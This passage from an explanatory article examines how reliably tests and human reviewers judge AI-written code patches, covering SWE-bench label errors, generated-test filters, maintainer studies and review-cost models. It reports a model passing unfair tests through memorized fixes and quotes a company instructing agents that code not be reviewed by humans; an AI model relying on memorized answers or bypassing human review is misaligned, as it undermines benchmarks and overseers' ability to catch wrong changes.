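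A model that has seen the reference patch can easily write tests that only this patch passes. SWE-ABS has a step for loosening such tests, but when the researchers inspected all 500 tasks, they still found overly specific tests in 53. In one, the testing tool pytest crashed when it displayed a certain kind of value. The reference patch happened to shorten the displayed value to 42 characters, and a new test required that limit.

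The researchers corrected or removed these tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Without the 53 tasks, there are 1,683 rejections (15.2%). Even after correction, the new tests rejected at least one patch on 45 of the 53 tasks (85%), compared with 206 of the other 447 (46%). Some of the corrected tests may therefore still be too strict.

Yu and colleagues also examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Some rejections are debatable, though. For example, the new tests rejected 25 patches to Django's PostgreSQL client for not converting a numeric password to text. The issue was a request to pass the password to the client in a different way, and it is arguable whether that includes numeric passwords.

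### Correct patches labelled incorrect

OpenAI looked for the opposite error, correct patches that fail the tests, in its February 2026 review of SWE-bench Verified. It chose the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 26 they checked behaviour that the task description didn't mention.

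For example, one task was to make Pylint, a code checker, use type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a new function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working fix that uses another name fails. A SymPy task came from a pull request that resolved three issues. The model receives only one of these issues, but the tests cover all three.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because models are more likely to fail tasks with unfair tests. Even if none of the other 362 tasks were flawed, the 82 flawed tasks would make up 16% of the benchmark.

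A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original fix from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the issue, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from Django's release notes. So two patches that resolve an issue equally well can get different labels because one model has memorized more than the other.

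OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests, and others have tests that accept incomplete fixes.

The November 2026 study *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* covers all 500 Verified tasks and all 731 public Pro tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were given each task's issue and hidden tests, but not the reference patch, and asked whether a reasonable correct fix could fail the tests. Both models answered yes for 117 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 Pro tasks (35%). On a separate set of tasks with known answers, the two models together flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones.

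The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on the flagged Verified tasks, removing only requirements that the issue leaves open. They took 2,186 patches that had failed the tests for the issue but no regression tests, all from the top 30 systems, and reran them with the loosened tests; 1,331 (61%) passed. One issue asks Pylint to follow a standard that puts its data in `~/.local/share`, but the hidden test requires the cache directory. All 30 systems failed the original test and passed the loosened one.

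Another flagged task is the Django issue about read-only JSON values, an earlier example of test overfitting. The revised patch failed on a dictionary whose key was a pair of strings. A JSON field can't store such a dictionary, so an administrator would probably never see the misleading display. When the researchers removed that case from the test and reran 20 of the failed patches, all 20 passed.

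The 61% is an upper limit on the share of these patches that are correct, because loosening any test lets more patches pass. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of 417 failed patches passed. Most of the patches that passed came from five tasks. In four of them, the patches the researchers inspected had missed a case closely related to the reported one. Some tests also became too loose. For example, the new Pylint test would accept `/tmp/pylint`, a location there is no reason in the issue to use.

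### How label errors change precision and recall

The first system in the e-Otter++ table, tools_claude-4-opus, appears in both of these audits. The filter, using tests written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a measured precision of 78.8% on this system's patches. On the full 500 tasks, 366 of the system's patches passed the hidden tests, but SWE-ABS rejected 74 of those, about a fifth.

Suppose that a fifth of the patches labelled correct are indeed wrong, and that the filter keeps them as often as it keeps the truly correct ones. Then a fifth of the kept patches labelled correct are also wrong, and precision is

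0.788 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.63

The base rate falls too, from 74.2% to 59.4%, so the filter adds a little under four percentage points instead of nearly five. (SWE-ABS also lowered the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. Despite the similar numbers, that is the share of issues an agent solved and has nothing to do with a filter.)

The filter may not keep both kinds of patch equally often, however. On the 449 issues in the e-Otter++ experiment, about 333 patches were labelled correct, and a fifth of those is 67. The filter kept about 242 of the 333, along with 65 patches labelled incorrect. The true precision and recall depend on how many of the 67 are among the 242:

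| Wrong patches kept, out of the 67 labelled correct | True precision | True recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 91% |
| Half | 68% | 78% |
| 73%, the same as for correct patches | 63% | 73% |
| All | 57% | 66% |

The measured figures are the same in every row, with a precision of 78.8% and a recall of 72.6%.

The true precision is probably somewhat above 63%. A generated test might catch the mistake in a wrong patch that passes the hidden tests, so the filter should keep a smaller share of these patches than of correct ones. The difference may be small, because half of the wrong patches in PatchDiff's sample broke something unrelated to the issue, which a reproduction test isn't designed to detect.

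Precision could also be below 63% if the patches and tests are based on the same misreadings, which is a particular risk here because Claude models wrote both.

In the first row of the table, the filter correctly rejects all 67 wrong patches, but the benchmark counts each one as a correct patch lost. Measured recall is therefore 73%, although the filter kept 91% of the patches that are actually correct. The same would happen if the hidden tests for `parse_size` tried only kilobytes and a generated test also tried "1.5 MB". The generated test would reject patch C, which would lower measured recall and precision and make the more thorough test look worse.

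Patches wrongly labelled incorrect instead lower the measured precision, because the benchmark counts them as false acceptances when the filter rightly keeps them. The same system failed 134 of the 500 tasks, and on 49 of them (37%) its patch passes the loosened tests from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. If all 49 are correct, and so are 37% of the 65 kept patches labelled incorrect, precision rises from 63% back to about 71%.

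Label errors also limit how well any filter can score. If both audits are right about every patch, a perfect filter would keep 292 of the 366 patches labelled correct and 49 of the 134 labelled incorrect. Its measured recall would be 80%, its false acceptance rate 37% and its likelihood ratio 2.2. If only half of the reported label errors are real, the ratio would be about 4.8. The filter's measured ratio of 1.3 for this system is still poor, but label errors may explain part of the shortfall.

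Label errors distort SWEPatchTest's joint validation rate even more. Wu and colleagues point out that the benchmark's labels come from hidden tests, and a single mislabelled patch in a task's pool makes even a perfect test fail. If 1% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect test writer would score about 26%, the same as the test with 99% accuracy in the earlier example.

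## How does the filter compare with manual review?

A reviewer can judge things that a test of a few inputs doesn't cover: whether the patch does what the user wanted, what else it changes, whether it is secure and whether the project can maintain it. But reading a patch takes minutes or hours instead of seconds, and reviewers make mistakes.

Suppose a patch for `parse_size` changes the last line to `int(eval(number) * UNITS[unit])`. It returns 1536 for "1.5 KB", so it passes a test that checks only that result. But Python's `eval()` runs its input as code, so anyone who can supply a file size could run commands on the machine. An experienced reviewer would probably reject the patch immediately. A model could write a test that catches the problem, but nothing in the issue suggests one.

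Even patch A, the correct fix, has a side effect. Python's `float()` also reads scientific notation, so the function now accepts "1e3 KB", which used to raise an error. The issue doesn't mention this, and only the project's developers can decide whether it is acceptable.

By contrast, Patch B's only fault is a misplaced bracket, which a tired reviewer could easily miss but a test catches immediately.

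### How reliable are reviewers?

Reviewers often disagree about whether a patch is correct. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le and colleagues (2019) had 35 developers judge 189 patches from automatic repair tools. Each patch had five reviewers, and all five agreed on only 118 patches (62%). If reviewers judged independently and each had the same chance of departing from the usual answer on every patch, that chance would be about 9%, or one patch in eleven. The disagreements probably cluster on the harder patches, though. Some patches may not have a clear answer, since Wang and colleagues couldn't decide about most of the suspicious patches they inspected.

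People also find mistakes that tests miss. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran the repair agent Passerine 20 times on each of 178 bugs, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each bug came with a test known to be valid, so no model had to write one. One researcher read the patches that passed, consulting two others on complex cases. A patch counted as valid if it behaved the same way as the developers' fix.

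| Source of the bug report | Bugs | Bugs with a patch that passed | Bugs with a patch judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Sanitizers | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| Test-order analyser | 50 | 68% | 24% |

Passerine produced a passing patch for 73% of the machine-reported bugs, counting both kinds together, and manual inspection confirmed a valid patch for 43% of these bugs. Across all 178 bugs, it produced a passing patch for 93, and inspection confirmed a valid one for 57 of those.

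Much of the gap comes from the last row. The bugs in that row are tests that fail when a project's tests run in a particular order, and a patch passed if it removed the failure in the one order given in the bug report. Rondon and colleagues suggest that trying more orders would reject more of the wrong patches, so better tests could replace some of the manual review here. The developers' tests were stricter for bugs reported by people, and 14 of the 20 such bugs with a passing patch also had a valid one.

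The researchers could compare each patch with the developers' fix, which ordinary reviewers don't have. Their standard may also have excluded a few good patches that solve the problem differently.

### What maintainers reject

Maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, require more than correctness. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and they did not know which patches people had written.

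The maintainers accepted only 68% of the merged patches. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that pass the hidden tests. The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the reported problem. Better tests could catch some of the patches that damage other code or don't fix the problem, but would do little about code quality.

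If we treat the maintainers as a filter, the 68% is their recall on patches that the projects merged. That is within the 41% to 76% range of the AI-written tests from SWEPatchTest discussed earlier, although those tests judged correctness, not fitness to merge. The 68% is based on only 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 54% to 80%.

The review conditions probably lowered the maintainers' recall. They could not run tests or style checks, though they knew the patches had passed automated tests. Most of their objections to the merged patches were minor, since on average they rated these patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable. Authors ordinarily make the changes a reviewer asks for, but the agents had no chance to do so. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write mergeable patches, and newer models may do better.

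METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, shows that a test result can be a poor guide to the rest of a patch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its patches by hand. None was ready to merge, though four passed the maintainers' tests. Of those four, one had a fault in its core function, three lacked proper documentation, three had formatting or type errors, and all needed more tests. Except for faults in core function, these problems were about as common among the 11 patches that failed.

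No study seems to have compared people and generated tests on the same patches. The Google and METR studies come closest, but both used tests that already existed or that developers had written. Neither study planted known faults in patches and counted how many the reviewers caught. So it isn't clear how often a reviewer would approve a wrong AI-written patch, which is the equivalent of the filter's false acceptance rate.

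### Review when patches outnumber reviewers

These studies paid people to review patches carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its developers to double their output with AI. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

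The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while about half continued to get an approval without comment. AI review bots, which comment on code, covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%.

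These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was also growing. Combined with that growth, they imply that the number nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The number with a written comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and most of the extra work was approving pull requests without comment.

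The lighter review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they point out that such measures miss many defects and maintenance problems, and that the company may have applied its AI label mostly to safer changes.

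AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and they took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, so reviewers were not simply approving the ones they looked at.

According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), some developers see human review as the bottleneck that cancels AI's productivity gains, while others want people to stay accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM takes the first view to its limit and instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." *Level Up!* also warns that heavy review loads can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

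A filter may therefore replace quick approvals rather than careful reviews. It could also make careful review possible again by leaving people fewer patches to read.

### How much reading does a filter save?

If a share *q* of the patches is correct, a reviewer must read 1/*q* patches on average to find a correct one. The table shows this number for four of the filters discussed earlier, based on the calculated rates and the assumption that reviewers recognise a correct patch when they read one.

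| Filter | Patches read per correct fix, no filter | Kept patches only | Rejected patches only | Share of rejected patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWT-Bench, SWE-agent | 5.5 | 2.1 | 6.4 | 16% |
| Google, 2026 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 13% |
| Otter++, third-ranked system | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 52% |
| e-Otter++ with Claude, top system | 1.35 | 1.27 | 1.56 | 64% |

With SWE-agent in 2024, the filter cut the amount a reviewer had to read per correct fix by more than half. Mündler and colleagues argued that without suitable tests, the effort of checking so many wrong patches by hand would outweigh the benefit of the correct ones. But with the strongest system that Ahmed and colleagues tested, the filter cut the reading per correct fix by only 6%.

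The column for rejected patches also shows how many reviews a filter saves for each correct fix it loses. Filtering saved more than six reviews per lost fix with SWE-agent, but only about one and a half with the top system.

A patch counts as correct here if it passes the hidden tests. If maintainers would merge only half of those patches, reviewers would read twice as many of the top system's patches per mergeable fix as per correct one, about 2.7 without the filter and 2.5 with it. This assumes that the generated tests don't help distinguish mergeable patches from other correct ones.

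People have rarely checked rejected patches directly. METR's maintainers read 31 patches that had failed the hidden tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. That share is far below the 64% in the table, which is expected because the developers who wrote the hidden tests knew the fix. METR also didn't choose the 31 patches at random.

### When is a patch worth reading?

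Let *c* be the cost of reviewing a patch, *V* the value of merging a correct fix and *H* the harm of merging a wrong one. Suppose a share *x* of the patches in a pile is correct, and a reviewer approves a share *r* of the correct patches and *s* of the wrong ones. Reviewing the pile is worthwhile if

*xrV* − (1 − *x*)*sH* > *c*

For a reviewer who makes no mistakes, *r* is 1 and *s* is 0, so the condition becomes

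*V*/*c* > 1/*x*

The right-hand side is the number of patches read per correct fix, so the previous table also gives the break-even points. In the SWT-Bench case, the filter is useful if a correct fix is worth between 2.1 and 6.4 reviews. Below that range, even the kept patches aren't worth reading, and above it, the rejected patches are worth reading too. For e-Otter++ and the top system, the range is only 1.27 to 1.56 reviews.

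In METR's 2025 study, the 18 tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average, and the researchers estimated that an agent's patch that passed the tests would need another 26 minutes of work. Such a patch would therefore save about 52 minutes. By this rough estimate, the SWT-Bench filter is useful if a review takes between 8 and 25 minutes. The e-Otter++ filter is useful only if a review takes between 33 and 41 minutes. If reviews are shorter, reviewing every patch is better than using this filter.

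These estimates come from only four passing patches, and the tasks were much larger than typical SWE-bench issues. Even a wrong patch may save some time. By the same estimates, the 11 patches that failed the tests would have needed about 48 minutes of work each, less than starting from scratch. That would be another reason to review the rejected patches.

Reviewers make mistakes, which matter most when few patches are correct. The last column below assumes that a reviewer approves 90% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones, and that merging a wrong patch does twice as much harm as merging a correct one does good. All three numbers are invented.

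| Patches to review | Share correct | Break-even value of a fix, perfect reviewer | Break-even value, fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWT-Bench, all | 18% | 5.5 reviews | never worthwhile |
| SWT-Bench, kept | 48% | 2.1 reviews | 4.5 reviews |
| SWT-Bench, rejected | 16% | 6.4 reviews | never worthwhile |
| e-Otter++, all | 74% | 1.35 reviews | 1.8 reviews |
| e-Otter++, kept | 79% | 1.27 reviews | 1.6 reviews |
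| e-Otter++, rejected | 64% | 1.56 reviews | 2.3 reviews |

Without the filter, the fallible reviewer would do more harm than good on SWE-agent's patches, even if reviewing took no effort. So many of the patches are wrong that the harm from those approved by mistake outweighs the benefit of the fixes. The filter makes the review worthwhile, which is a larger benefit than the reading it saves. With the stronger system, the review is worthwhile with or without the filter.

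The tests cost little compared with manual review. The ten Claude-written tests that e-Otter++ generates for each issue cost about $1.70 in total, which would pay for about one minute of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour.

### Who should read which patches?

A team could automatically merge the patches that the filter keeps and have people read only the rejected ones. The table compares the options for the top system's 449 patches, using the e-Otter++ filter with Claude's tests and assuming that the reviewer makes no mistakes.

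| Design | Patches read | Correct fixes merged | Wrong patches merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 449 | 333 | 0 |
| Filter, then review what is kept | 307 | 242 | 0 |
| Merge what is kept, review what is rejected | 142 | 333 | 65 |
| Merge what is kept, discard the rest | 0 | 242 | 65 |
| Merge everything | 0 | 333 | 116 |

Reviewing only the rejected patches takes less than a third of the reading and still finds every correct fix, but it merges 65 wrong patches that nobody has read. Reading the kept patches as well would take 307 more reviews and catch all 65. That is worthwhile if a wrong merge does more harm than the cost of 307/65, or about 4.7, reviews. In general the threshold is

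*H*/*c* > 1/(1 − *q*)

where *q* is the precision of the filter. At 15 minutes per review, 4.7 reviews is a little over an hour. Many wrong patches would cost a team more than that to find and undo, so this filter isn't precise enough to replace review in most projects. For Otter++ on the third-ranked system, with a precision of 92%, the threshold is about 12 reviews, or three hours.

Reviewing the rejected patches instead of the kept ones saves 165 reviews and gains 91 fixes, but adds 65 wrong merges. It is better only if *H* is below about 2.5*c* + 1.4*V*. That might be true for an internal tool whose mistakes are easy to reverse, but it is unlikely for code that handles payments.

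When an agent has written several patches for a bug, a filter can also change which one a reviewer sees first. Wu and colleagues compare two automatic filters. Without a filter, the top-ranked patch was correct in 176 cases. The older filter, PATCH-SIM, which compares how tests run before and after a patch, reduced that by 28%, to 127. The newer one, PRISM, raised it to 185 and cut the number of patches to inspect before reaching a first correct fix from 609 to 537. So a filter that removes many wrong patches can still leave reviewers worse off if it also removes correct ones from the top of the list.

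### Showing the reviewer the test

A reviewer could also read every patch alongside the test and its result. For patch B, the log would show 1024 where the issue specifies 1536. For patch D, it would show that the test failed only because of the wording of an error message, which the reviewer could check against the issue in seconds. The filter discards both patches, but a reviewer with the log would keep D.

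This design doesn't reduce the number of patches to read, so it can save time only by making each review shorter. In the e-Otter++ example, if test results shortened each review by 32%, reading all 449 patches with the results would take no longer than reading the 307 kept patches without them. Reviewers would also see the 91 correct patches that the filter discards. None of these studies measured how much time a test result saves a reviewer.

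Google's code owners want the tests because they give them confidence and help a patch meet the company's coding standards. So in the 2026 work whose filtering results appear above, Cheng and colleagues had the agent write the fix and the test together. They tried three sets of instructions on the same 120 bugs: write the test first, write the fix first, or use either order. For comparison, they also asked the agent for only a fix or only a test.

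When the agent could choose the order, it usually edited the code before the test. It fixed eight bugs that the fix-only version missed, and missed four that the fix-only version fixed. Cheng and colleagues think both differences could be due to chance.

Tests were somewhat better evidence when the agent had to write them before the fix. Among runs that the agent finished, 53% of the tests that were fail-to-pass on its own patch were valid when it had to write the test first, compared with 44% when it had to write the fix first. Keeping only patches with a fail-to-pass test gave a precision of 48% when the test came first and 43% when the fix came first. This fits what Konstantinou and colleagues found about tests written after the code.

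Google's system shows a reviewer at most one patch per bug, and its original rule for choosing that patch favored patches without tests. It grouped identical patches and picked one from the largest group, preferring shorter patches in a tie. Tests vary more than fixes do, so patches with tests ended up in small groups and were usually not chosen, and their length put them at a disadvantage in ties.

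Cheng and colleagues compared this rule with three others. The first groups patches by their fix and by whether they include a test. The second groups them by the fix alone, then gives priority to a patch with a test. The third rejects every patch without a test. In the table, a correct fix is one that passes the developers' test, and recall is the share of fixable bugs for which the system chose a correct patch.

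| Rule | Precision, correct fix | Recall, correct fix | Precision, correct fix and valid test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Group by fix and presence of a test | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Prefer a patch with a test | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Reject patches without a test | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.24 |

Requiring a test hardly reduced the reviewers' work. They would read 3.1 patches per correct fix instead of 3.3, but would get a correct fix for only 54% of the fixable bugs instead of 81%. Preferring a patch with a test, without requiring one, doubled the share of chosen patches that had both a correct fix and a valid test, and recall fell by only five percentage points.

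Requiring a test would also be stricter than Google's practice for some bugs. Only 39% of the null-pointer fixes that its developers wrote in 2024 added or changed a test.

Reviewers still have to read the test as critically as the patch. When the agent could choose whether to write the test or the patch first, only 45% of the tests that failed without its patch and passed with it were valid. A reviewer who took such a test as proof that the bug was gone would often be relying on a test that the developers' own fix fails.
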